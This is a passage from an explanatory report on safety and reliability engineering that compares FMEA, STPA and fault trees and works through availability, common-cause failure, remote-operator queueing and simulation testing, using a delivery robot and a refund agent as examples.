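Shebl and colleagues list further problems, drawing on an earlier critique by Bowles. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can be products of the three ratings, and very different failures can have the same product. A score of 72 could describe a frequent, very dangerous failure that someone always notices (severity 9, occurrence 8, detection 1) or a frequent, trivial one that nobody notices (1, 8, 9). Small disagreements about one rating can also change the product a lot, depending on the other two. Raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 if occurrence and detection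 are both 8, while raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 24 if they are 3 and 8.

Some teams now rank failures by severity first. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, gives a second ranking number alongside the product of the three scores. This number is equivalent to subtracting one from each score and writing the results side by side as digits, with severity first. The possible failures included staff overriding a failed check of the radiation dose (9, 4, 10) and coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily (5, 8, 10). The coaching error ranks higher by the product, 400 to 360, but the dose error ranks higher by the severity-first number, 839 to 479.

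But this method gives severity too much weight. It ranks a failure that scores 10, 1, 1 (900) above one that scores 9, 10, 10 (899), even though the first almost never happens and the second is common and almost impossible to notice. The handbook that the American and German car industries published jointly in 2019 replaces the product with an "action priority". The team looks up each combination of scores in a table, which gives most weight to severity and assigns a high, medium or low priority. This avoids the arithmetic, but the result still depends on the team's scores.

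### STPA and the command to cross

Nancy Leveson developed STPA for accidents in which every component meets its requirements. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method's four steps, which would apply to the delivery robot as follows.

1. The analysts define losses and hazards. A loss is harm that the people involved will not accept, such as an injury. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings, such as the robot standing in a traffic lane.
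2. They draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The robot's diagram would include its crossing software, motors, cameras and remote operator, and the shop that sets delivery times.
3. They look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in some situation.
4. They write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about or how a safe command could fail to take effect.

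In the third step, the analysts consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. The table applies them to "cross now".

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | A cause with no broken part |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not give it | The robot waits on a narrow traffic island and forces pedestrians into the road | The software waits for a longer gap than the traffic ever leaves |
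| The system gives it when it should not | The robot sets off in front of a car | Glare from a wet road hides the car |
| The system gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot sets off just as the signal is about to change | A remote operator approves the crossing from video that is three seconds old |
| The system stops it too soon or continues it too long | The robot halts halfway across | A rule stops the robot whenever a pedestrian comes within a metre |

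The analysts then write safety constraints to prevent these situations. For example, the robot must reject any approval based on images more than half a second old. Once it has started to cross, it must continue to the nearest kerb if it can do so without touching anyone.

The number of cases grows quickly. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 commands could produce 80 unsafe control actions, and that four kinds of loss scenario for each action would make 320 scenarios.

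### Harm with no broken part

An FMEA team could examine every part involved in the delayed approval and find nothing broken. The video link is within its permitted delay, the operator has followed the instructions, and the motors have moved as commanded. The delay appears in the worksheet only if someone counts three seconds as a failure. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that it applies STPA to a robot that helps with breast scans because engineers designed older techniques for failures of single components.

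The vision software performs poorly in glare even when no part is broken. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers harm from such performance limits, including in conditions nobody foresaw. An STPA team would ask why the robot might set off in front of a car, but would not think of glare unless somebody knew or suspected that reflections were a problem.

The difference between the two methods is smaller when an FMEA covers functions as well as parts. A team can then list "does not detect a car" as a failure without knowing why it might happen. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) uses a similar approach for a driverless vehicle. It identifies eight hazards by considering how each function could be lost, do more than intended, do less than intended, or work intermittently.

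Even so, the German car industry association VDA (2025), which co-published the 2019 handbook, acknowledges that the current form of FMEA has methodological limits for software, and offers other methods to use alongside it. Wang and Wagner (2018) add that FMEA and fault trees need a detailed and stable design. Analysts can begin STPA with a rough diagram, while the design is still easy to change.

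### Whether STPA finds more

Few studies compare FMEA and STPA directly. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Every group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system. The students were trained in each method and then had up to two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

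| Method | Average share of the requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure recall, which normally means the share of all real requirements that a method finds. But the three averages add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided each group's count by the three groups' combined count. If so, a group could raise its score by listing more requirements, even trivial or mistaken ones. The share of types covered is a better guide, and by that measure STPA was only slightly ahead of FMEA.

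STPA also took the longest, and its groups used nearly all of the two hours, so they might have found more with extra time. Per minute, they reported about 10% more requirements than the FMEA groups. The differences in the first column were statistically significant, but each method's average came from only three group reports, and the students had little experience with safety analysis.

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a car system that warns of a collision and then brakes. One researcher found 22 hazards using STPA, and another found 21 using FMEA. Eleven of the STPA hazards had no match in the FMEA list, and eight of the FMEA hazards had none in the STPA list. The two methods found similar shares of software hazards, which STPA is supposed to be better at finding, and neither found any hazards caused by human error. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially delayed or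 missing messages between parts. FMEA includes a way to set priorities, which STPA lacks.

Each method was applied by only one analyst, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industrial experience, and the STPA analyst had at most five years in the field. STPA may have partly made up for its analyst's shorter experience, or the two analysts may have noticed different things. The results support using both methods more than they support replacing one with the other.

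*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, using STPA to analyse the reliability of a service. Google concluded that if the analysis had come first, engineers would probably have learned from the defects it found how to prevent at least four major incidents. This is encouraging for reducing downtime, but Google made the judgement in hindsight and did not have a second team try FMEA on the same service.

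### Whether two teams agree

Differences between teams may matter as much as differences between methods. In 2009, Shebl and colleagues recruited staff at two hospitals in the same British health trust to carry out separate FMEAs on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams mapped the process in much the same way and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. They also scored failures so differently that they would have spent money on different problems.

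By this measure, the two hospital teams, who used the same method, agreed less than Sulaman and colleagues' two analysts, who used different methods. The teams shared 34% of the failures they listed, while half of the STPA hazards and 62% of the FMEA hazards for the car system matched one found with the other method. Giving medicines on a ward is much less strictly defined than a collision system with a fixed diagram, so this comparison does not show that the choice of method is unimportant. But with only one team per method, researchers could easily mistake a difference between people for a difference between methods.

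*Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* found more agreement on scores. Two groups of staff, one with full FMEA training and the other with a shortened version, scored possible failures in a breast cancer treatment. Only 5% of the risk priority numbers differed significantly, though there may have been too few scores to detect other differences. The result also doesn't show whether the groups would agree on which failures to list. In the lung radiotherapy study, staff scored 34 failures separately before they met. For half of the failures, the scores on at least one scale differed by more than five points out of ten. In discussion, the team then agreed on scores, removed two failures from the list and added four.

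A maker could use the overlap between two teams to estimate how much both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If two teams work independently and every failure is equally easy to find,

estimated total = failures found by team A × failures found by team B / failures found by both.

For the hospital teams, this gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures. Together they had found 83, so by this rough estimate about 64 would still be missing. The true number could be higher, because both teams are more likely to find the obvious failures, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate. It could also be lower if the teams described the same failure in different words.

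### What practitioners report

Lack of time is a common problem. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, during which staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight. They dropped seven for lack of time, three because the person in charge did not think the analysis was necessary, and one because they could not find a suitable process to study.

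Shebl, Franklin and colleagues, in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, interviewed 20 pharmacists and a nurse who led medicines teams in British hospitals. *Pop Quiz*, a Westgard QC blog post about the study, quotes one as saying "We wasted a lot of time on FMEA" before the team realised that it was not working. Another said that the same people had to do all the scoring, because results changed dramatically if the team changed halfway through. Westgard QC chose these remarks for effect, so they don't show how common such views were. The second remark fits the differences between the two hospital teams.

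Developers of machine-learning products seldom use FMEA or STPA, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, 2025), because both methods take many hours and require experienced safety engineers. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) found that machine-learning practitioners particularly valued STPA's focus on harms and its way of mapping complex systems. In the same project, researchers applied both methods to programs that generate images from text. They found STPA more structured and better at covering hazards that come from how a company organises its work and how it builds the model into a product. Because the researchers went on to build their own method on STPA, their preference for it is weaker evidence than a count of later failures would be.

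### Applying the methods to AI agents

A team doing an FMEA of a software agent has to analyse functions rather than parts, because a language model has no separate components for reading order numbers and applying the refund policy. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes agents as harder to analyse than ordinary software because the model is unpredictable and its decisions build on one another. A wrong order number at the first step can make every later step wrong, even if the agent carries out each of them correctly.

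STPA suits an agent better than FMEA in one respect, because analysts can examine the agent's commands without knowing how the model produces them. For the shop's refund agent, the command "pay refund" could be unsafe in all four ways. The agent might fail to issue it for a customer who is owed money, or issue it for the wrong account. It might issue the command before checking the policy. After a timeout, it might keep trying until it has paid twice. The analysts would also have to ask who can stop the agent, and how quickly that person would learn of a mistake.

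The companies that build the most capable models had published no such analysis when Mylius reviewed their safety frameworks in 2025. The companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius tried STPA on a published plan for supervising an AI agent inside a company and found possible causes of harm that an unstructured discussion might miss. No separate group discussed the plan without STPA for comparison, so it is unknown how many of these causes such a discussion would have missed.

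Some entries in these analyses are too general to act on. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities. STPA starts from broad constraints like this, but engineers cannot test one until later steps make it measurable. Scores for agents have a similar weakness. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of agent failures by how far the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting and whether anyone could detect the problem in time. These are sensible questions for a buyer, but the paper describes the ratings as illustrative judgements that nobody has checked against real harm.

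### Language models as analysts

Filling in hundreds of similar entries is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Raeisdanaei and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They gave it a diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system from the STPA handbook, with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA then graded the results.

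| Entries written by GPT-4o | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

Two earlier studies had found that about half or fewer of the entries were correct. But the score for loss scenarios is too high. The lists also contained hazards from other examples in the handbook, such as a satellite that cannot collect data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned these hazards rather than the aircraft's wheel brakes. The graders marked all 22 correct and useful, although the researchers had defined entries unrelated to the system as incorrect. If the graders had rejected those scenarios, 27 of the 50 would have counted as useful.

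The grades also don't measure omissions. A draft with no incorrect entries could still omit the command that later causes an accident. Raeisdanaei and colleagues measured omissions in a simpler task, in which GPT-4o had to decide which hazards could lead to which losses in five systems. Across 75 possible pairs, it missed none of the links in the handbook. It also proposed links that were not in the handbook, and these made up half of its proposals for a radiation therapy system. The researchers consider some of the extra links to be real ones that the handbook should have included. The handbook is public, so the model may have seen the answers in training.

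A conventional program can prevent some omissions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a blank entry for each of the four ways every command could be unsafe. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. With this tool, the analyses listed 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. But the model still draws up the losses, hazards and control structure without such a template. If the model left the remote operator out of the delivery robot's diagram, the tool would create no entries for the operator's commands, and the finished table would still look complete.

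Tetteh and colleagues also describe mistakes that a busy engineer might not notice. A model may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, or write a constraint as vague as "the system should be safe". Their tool searches for vague wording and unverified standards, though such text searches can't catch a wrong statement that is worded clearly and confidently. The tool will not produce a final report until an engineer corrects the flagged errors or gives a reason for ignoring them.

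The choice of model makes a large difference. Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design and searched the result for 29 safety principles. The analysis covered 26 of them with a pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8, and 15 with a weaker pair. The test was easier than analysing an unfamiliar system, because the tool's instructions to the models already contained the principles. *SAFARI* (2026) tests models on real industrial hazard analyses, which better indicate how the models would perform on new products.

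*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports case studies, on products such as electric scooters and car seats, in which ChatGPT found failures that people had missed. This is a low standard, because each of the two hospital teams also found 33 failures that the other had missed. A fairer test would give a language model and a second human team the same budget and count what each added to the first team's list. Until someone runs that test, a model is most useful for drafting a list that people then check and extend.

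### Failures that nobody listed

A list can contain only the failures its writers think of, and other failures may happen instead. Shebl and colleagues tested this by comparing their hospital teams' lists with three years of incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds the teams had listed. With so few reports, the true share could be from about 40% to nearly 80%, and staff may not have reported every incident. The teams also expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year.

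The nine unlisted incidents were surprisingly ordinary. Seven were missed doses, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route. The teams could have foreseen that a nurse might miss a dose, but they overlooked it. They would probably have noticed it if they had used STPA's question about what happens if nobody gives a command. Fixed questions are a good way for both people and language models to avoid such oversights.

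FMEA and STPA are much less help against failures nobody knows about. *Managing Trustworthiness in Advanced Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that people can learn what a trained system can do by watching it, but cannot discover all of its limits that way. If the robot's makers had never seen its vision software fail in glare, they could go through every question in both methods and still leave glare out.

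Records from similar systems can fill some of these gaps. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) collected 13,602 resolved problem reports and code changes from 40 widely used software projects for AI agents and examined 385 faults in detail. Failures rarely stayed within one component, so an FMEA team that considers components separately could miss some of them. A maker can check its own list against such a catalogue, but the catalogue contains only problems that have already happened and been reported.

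The delivery robot's makers could also repeat Shebl and colleagues' comparison on their own product by recording whether each new incident was on their list. They would learn how complete the list was and which kinds of failure they tend to overlook. For unlisted failures, they need protections that do not depend on knowing the cause. For example, a separate radar-triggered brake works whether the camera missed the car because of dirt, glare or a cause nobody listed.

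## Calculating downtime before deployment

Engineers estimate how often the delivery robot will be out of service, and for how long, by combining the failure and repair rates of its parts, because a list of possible failures does not provide this information. They also have to estimate how often several parts will fail for the same reason, which is usually the least certain figure and often the most important.

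### Fault trees

A fault tree traces one unwanted event, called the top event, back to its causes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) tells analysts to "think small" and write down only the immediate causes at each step. If no water comes out of a tap, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. An analyst who jumps straight to a burst main may miss a closed valve in between.

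Events are connected by OR gates, where any one cause is enough, and AND gates, where all the causes must occur. Suppose the top event is that the robot is stuck on a crossing for more than a minute. Any of four things could cause it, so they go under an OR gate. Two of the four happen only if both of two faults occur, so each has an AND gate below it.

| What leaves the robot stuck | Probability per mission (invented) |
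|---|---|
| The battery runs flat | 0.0002 |
| The motors fail | 0.0001 |
| The camera and the radar both fail | 0.005 × 0.002 = 0.00001 |
| The robot needs help, and no remote operator is free within a minute | 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 |
| Any of these | 0.00051, or about 1 in 2,000 |

Engineers call each of the four causes a minimal cut set, a combination of faults that together produce the top event but would not if any one of them were missing. The probabilities of independent faults multiply under an AND gate, and small probabilities approximately add under an OR gate. In this example, a perfect radar would hardly change the total, while an operator who was always free would reduce it by about 40%.

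NASA warns that analysts choose the wrong top event surprisingly often. They also tend to include too much detail, down to small parts that have no failure data. A team also cannot make a fault tree by joining the rows of an FMEA, because those rows do not record how failures combine.

### Availability from parts

The same logic gives availability. Suppose the shop's refund agent needs a language model, an order database and a payment service, which are available 99%, 99.5% and 98% of the time (invented figures). Engineers say that these parts are in series, because the agent stops if any one of them does. Its availability is the product of the three, 96.5%. If the shop adds a second payment service that is also available 98% of the time, the two are in parallel, and payments stop only when both are down:

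1 − 0.02 × 0.02 = 99.96%.

The agent's availability rises to 98.5%, provided the two services do not go down together.

For a single machine, the simplest model has two states, working and under repair. *POMDP-Based Routing for DTNs with Partial Knowledge and Dependent Failures* (2025), a paper on communication networks, sets out the standard version, in which a working machine fails at a constant rate λ and a failed one returns to work at a constant rate μ. The mean time between failures is 1/λ and the mean time to repair is 1/μ. A machine that is working at the start has a probability of working t hours later of

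A + (1 − A) × e^(−(λ + μ)t), where A = μ / (λ + μ).

A is the long-run availability, which is 86.2% for the delivery robot with 50 hours between failures and 8 hours out of service after each one. But if every robot in a trial starts the day in working order, average availability over an eight-hour shift is 94.4%. A one-day trial would therefore overstate the robots' long-run availability by about 8 percentage points.

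The assumption of a constant repair rate is unrealistic, because it implies that a repair that has already taken all day is no closer to finishing than one that has just begun. The assumption affects the hour-by-hour curve but not the long-run figure, which depends only on the two averages.

### Where the hours go

The eight hours out of service include several stages, most of which are not repair. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) describes who handles each stage for a driverless vehicle. A fleet manager notices the problem, and a remote operator tries to solve it. If that fails, a field operator goes to the vehicle and drives it or takes it away. The vehicle must also be checked before it returns to work. According to *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026), European rules let a fully automated vehicle leave its stopped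 position only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone.

The table divides the robot's outage into five stages and gives one way to shorten each. All the figures are invented.

| Stage | Time | Possible change | Time saved | Cost per breakdown | Cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 30 min | The robot sends an alarm when it stops | 24 min | £1 | £2.50 |
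| Diagnosing | 30 min | It also sends its fault log | 15 min | £2 | £8 |
| Waiting for help | 5 h | The operator runs a second van | 3 h | £45 | £15 |
| Repairing | 1 h 30 min | Mechanics replace whole units | 1 h | £40 | £40 |
| Checking | 30 min | The robot tests itself | 15 min | £5 | £20 |

The alarm costs the least per hour saved, but it can save few hours and raises availability only from 86.2% to 86.8%. The second van costs more per hour saved but raises availability to 90.9%. All five changes together would raise it to 94.2%.

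Skipping the check saves half an hour but can make the average outage longer. Suppose that one repair in five does not work. With a check, mechanics find the problem at the depot and repeat the repair, and the average outage is 8.5 hours. Without one, the robot breaks down in the street again and has to wait for another van, so the average rises to 9.4 hours.

### Two brakes and a shared cause

Suppose the robot has two brakes, either of which can stop it, and each fails once in 1,000 missions. If they fail independently, both fail on the same mission once in a million. If 5% of each brake's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a bad batch of brake pads, the probability of losing both is

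0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005, or about 1 in 20,000.

That is about fifty times as often as the independent calculation predicts, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. A third brake of the same kind would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too. NASA gives a similar example with three parts that each fail one time in 1,000. The chance that all three fail is one in a billion if the failures are independent, and one in 100,000 if 1% of failures have a shared cause.

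Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) notes that it is still the default way to model common causes in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems. The right value is hard to find. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that companies often record failures separately for each component, so they know a lot about how often a part fails but very little about how often several fail together.

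Longer records reduce the uncertainty only slowly. Suppose the makers log 100 brake failures in 50,000 missions and never see both brakes fail at once. By the 3/n rule, up to 3% of such incidents could still be shared. Each shared incident counts as a failure of both brakes, so the beta factor could be about 6%, and the chance of losing both brakes about 1 in 17,000 per mission. Dividing 3 by the 50,000 missions gives the same limit without any data on the individual brakes. Analyzing a system part by part therefore does not avoid the need for long trials unless engineers have another reason to believe the shared fraction is small.

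One such reason is that the parts work differently. Kröger and Brettin cite experience from nuclear power, where operators needed emergency generators of different designs, as well as more of them, to make failure extremely unlikely. The delivery robot could have one friction brake and one that works through the motor. Sensors are harder to make independent. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that using different kinds of sensor can often reduce shared weaknesses in performance but not remove them entirely. For example, heavy rain affects both a camera and a lidar, though not equally.

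### A fleet that stops together

Besides having the same brake pads, robots in a fleet may all run the same software version, so a bad update reaches every one of them. They may also use the same map. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) suggests that a government could halt driverless cars across a city just by marking roads as closed on that map. The robots may depend on one mobile network to reach their operators, and a power cut can shut down traffic signals and chargers at the same time.

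Average availability does not show whether robots fail independently or together. It is 96% in both cases for a fleet of 1,000 robots that are each out of service 4% of the time. If they fail independently, about 40 are out at any moment, and rarely fewer than 20 or more than 60. The company could keep 1,000 robots working almost all the time by buying about 60 spares. If they all fail together, the company has a full fleet 96% of the time and no robots for a total of about two weeks a year. Spares that run the same software would stop too.

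A buyer should therefore also ask how often more than, say, a tenth of the fleet is out of service at once. This almost never happens in the first case, but it happens 4% of the time in the second.

Repairs also take longer when many robots fail together. If each robot in a fleet of 1,000 fails about once in 50 hours, about 20 break down every hour, and 25 vans that each recover one robot an hour can keep up. But if all 1,000 failed at once, the same vans would need 40 hours to collect them. An average repair time measured in ordinary weeks would greatly understate that delay.

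### Remote help as a queue

Many stopped robots need only an answer from a remote operator. Suppose 1,000 robots each need help once every two hours and each answer takes one minute. Operators then receive 500 requests an hour, which take 500 minutes to answer and keep 8.3 people busy.

Nine operators could do this work, but requests arrive unevenly, so some robots would have to wait. Call centres calculate the wait with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall applies to driverless cars. If A is the average number of busy operators (8.3 here) and N is the number on duty, the probability that a request has to wait is

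P = W / (W + the sum of A^k / k! for k from 0 to N − 1), where W = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A).

The average wait is P times the length of an answer, divided by N − A.

| Operators on duty | Average wait | Requests that wait more than a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 68 seconds | 39% |
| 10 | 18 seconds | 9% |
| 11 | 7 seconds | 2% |
| 12 | 3 seconds | 0.4% |

With eleven operators, the chance is 2%, the figure used in the fault tree. With nine operators, waits of more than a minute would be almost twenty times as common.

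The formula assumes that requests are independent, and a shared cause breaks that assumption. If a power cut disables the traffic signals and every robot asks for help every ten minutes, operators receive 6,000 requests an hour, and handling them takes 100 operators. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a similar surge of requests created a backlog during San Francisco's blackout of December 2025.

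Eleven operators can answer only 660 requests an hour. The queue grows until the robots still moving send no more than 660 requests an hour. If each robot needs help again ten minutes after it starts moving, half the fleet would stop in just over eight minutes. The queue would level off with about 110 robots moving and 890 stopped, and each answer would take about 80 minutes to arrive.

The power cut also changes the last branch of the fault tree, which multiplied a 1% chance of needing help by a 2% chance that nobody was free. The robot now needs help twelve times as often and almost never gets it within a minute, so the branch rises from 0.02% to about 12%. The robot would get stuck on roughly one mission in eight, although none of its own parts had failed.

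*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models such surges for driverless taxis, with batches of 100 to 500 requests, and still finds that remote help could be efficient. Operators may also be able to handle several requests at once. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, they could do so within limits, and were more satisfied with two requests than with one. But those operators were alert and rested, and 11 operators handling two requests each would still do the work of only 22.

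The makers could instead have the robot check the length of the queue before it leaves the kerb. It would still have to wait for an answer, but it would wait on the pavement.

Outsiders cannot do this calculation for real fleets. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. If an answer took one minute (an invented figure), they could give at most 4,200 answers an hour, or one per vehicle every 43 minutes. How much spare capacity that leaves depends on how often the vehicles request help. All seven companies questioned in a 2026 investigation in the US Senate refused to disclose that rate, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

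### Degraded modes and fallback states

After a fault, a vehicle can carry on as normal, continue in a degraded mode (such as driving slowly), or bring itself to a stop. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) argue that designers should choose among these responses before deciding which parts to duplicate. If the delivery robot's camera fails, a simple radar may be enough for it to reach the nearest kerb, but it probably needs a second camera to finish the delivery.

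A degraded mode can also shorten outages. Suppose it let the robot return to the depot by itself in 60% of breakdowns, instead of waiting five hours for a van. The average outage would fall from eight hours to five (ignoring the trip home), and availability would rise to 90.9%, the same gain as from the second van.

Someone still has to decide whether a robot working at reduced performance counts as available. *MMAPs to model complex multi-state systems with vacation policies* (2025) models machines with several levels of performance and a repair shop that is not always staffed. It calculates availability by adding up the probabilities of all the states that count as operational, so an operator could raise the figure just by counting "half speed" as operational.

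If a driverless car cannot go on at all, it enters what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. The standard definition, quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The paper also explains that such a stop may still be unsafe, because the lowest risk available may be unacceptable.

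Stopping can put other people in danger. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless vehicles that stopped in the way of ambulances, buses and trams. In one case, cars that pulled over because of severe weather in Austin, Texas, partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. The reports were chosen as examples of stops that went wrong, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

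Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for a car to make such a stop, including flash ice, power failure and interference by passengers. They worked through five of these reasons with small groups of experts, as a series of yes-or-no questions. In most cases the car could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving against the traffic rules or in conditions it wasn't designed for.

They also found that regulations require the stop but give little detail on what should happen next, and nothing on how to remove a car that cannot be fixed on the spot. A remote operator may have to choose between leaving a car in a motorway lane and moving it to the shoulder, when it could swerve or lose its connection on the way. Sometimes neither option is acceptable. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive in places where it could not stop at an acceptable risk, even if it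 can drive there well. For the delivery robot, this might rule out any crossing too wide to finish on a failing motor.

### Failure rates that change

These calculations work best for parts such as motors, whose failure rates stay fairly steady until they wear out. The failure rate of learned software depends on where and when the robot works, and it can change with every update. Engineers can model the rate as falling over time as developers fix problems, but the forecast then depends heavily on how fast they assume it falls. In an example from *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025), a driverless car needs four trillion miles to reach a target failure rate under the faster of two plausible rates of improvement, and about 250 million times as many under the slower one.

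*Matrix asymptotic calculus for plug-in maximum likelihood estimators in finite Markov chains* (2026) gives general formulas for availability and repair time in models with any number of working and failed states. An engineer could use them to model wet nights as a separate state with a higher failure rate. But the formulas require the probability of moving from each state to every other, and a new software version may change those probabilities before anyone has measured them.

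For learned software, the makers also need two repair times, one for getting a robot back to work and one for removing the cause of the failure. If glare makes the robot stop on a wet night, a remote operator can have it moving again in a minute, but glare could still stop it again. Removing that weakness may mean collecting more images, retraining the vision software and repeating the trials.

The second can account for much of the downtime. Suppose the makers withdraw the whole fleet on wet nights for six weeks in winter while they retrain the software. Because 30% of winter crossings happen on wet nights, each robot loses about 3.5% of the year's service, nearly as much as it loses in a year to ordinary two-hour repairs. Unlike with those repairs, all the robots are out of service on the same nights.

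## Simulation and fault injection

In a simulator, the delivery robot's makers can stage a child stepping into its path, or its camera failing halfway across a road, as often as they like. They cannot put real children at risk to see whether the robot stops, and they could wait years for the camera to fail at that moment on a real road. They run the robot's real software inside a computer model of the street, which supplies camera images and radar readings and moves the model robot as the software commands. They can also break parts on purpose, in the model or on a real robot. These tests are good at showing that a failure exists but are much weaker evidence of how rare it is, because any estimate of its rarity also depends on how closely the model matches the street.

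### From a description to exact values

A simulated test starts as a description in words, which is then made precise in two steps. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) calls this description a functional scenario and gives the example of a car following a truck in the right-hand lane of a motorway, in a curve. A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges of values for the width of the lane, the radius of the curve, the position of each vehicle and so on. It can also include how often each value occurs, and conditions such as the truck being ahead of the car. A concrete scenario gives each of these parameters one exact value.

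| Level | The delivery robot's version (invented) |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a wet night, a car approaches while the robot waits to cross |
| Logical | Car's speed 20–60 km/h, distance 10–80 m, rain 1–10 mm an hour, street lighting 5–30 lux |
| Concrete | Car's speed 42 km/h, distance 35 m, rain 4 mm an hour, street lighting 12 lux |

Testers can run only a concrete scenario as a test, and they still have to specify the robot's correct response. In this example, the car would arrive in three seconds, so the robot should wait.

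Each range contains infinitely many values, so nobody can test them all. Testing only ten values for each of ten quantities would require ten billion runs, which would take 317 years at one second per run. A thousand computers could finish in about four months, but with three more quantities they too would need 317 years.

A grid of values also leaves gaps. Ten evenly spaced speeds from 20 to 60 km/h are about 4.4 km/h apart, so tests at those speeds would miss a fault that appeared only between 30 and 33 km/h. Zhao and colleagues give this arbitrary spacing as one reason to doubt claims that a set of tests has "covered" a system's operating conditions.

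### The cost of random runs

The simplest alternative is to draw scenarios at random, each as often as it occurs in real use, and count the failures. This estimates the probability of failure per scenario directly, but it is slow when failures are rare. As with road deaths, the precision depends on how many failures the testers see, and a typical error of 10% requires about 100. If the robot fails once in a million crossings, the makers need

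n = 1 / (0.000001 × 0.1²) = 100 million runs.

Being 95% sure that an estimate is within 10% of the true value would take 384 million simulation runs. At ten seconds per run, even 100 million runs take 32 years of computing. A company with 5,000 computers could finish those 100 million runs in just over two days, but it would have to start again after every software update.

### Oversampling the dangerous cases

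Importance sampling reduces the cost by running dangerous scenarios more often than they really occur and then correcting for this. Each run has a weight:

weight = real probability of the scenario / its probability in the test.

To estimate the failure rate, testers add up the weights of the runs that failed and divide by the total number of runs.

Suppose the robot makes a dangerous mistake only when a cyclist comes out from behind a parked van. A cyclist does this at one crossing in 10,000, and the robot gets 1% of those crossings wrong, so it fails at one crossing in a million overall. (These figures are invented.) The makers put the cyclist in half of their simulated crossings, so they weight each of those runs by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, the robot meets the cyclist 10,000 times and fails about 100 times. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a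 million. If the cyclist appeared only as often as in real life, the makers would need about 100 million runs to get the same precision.

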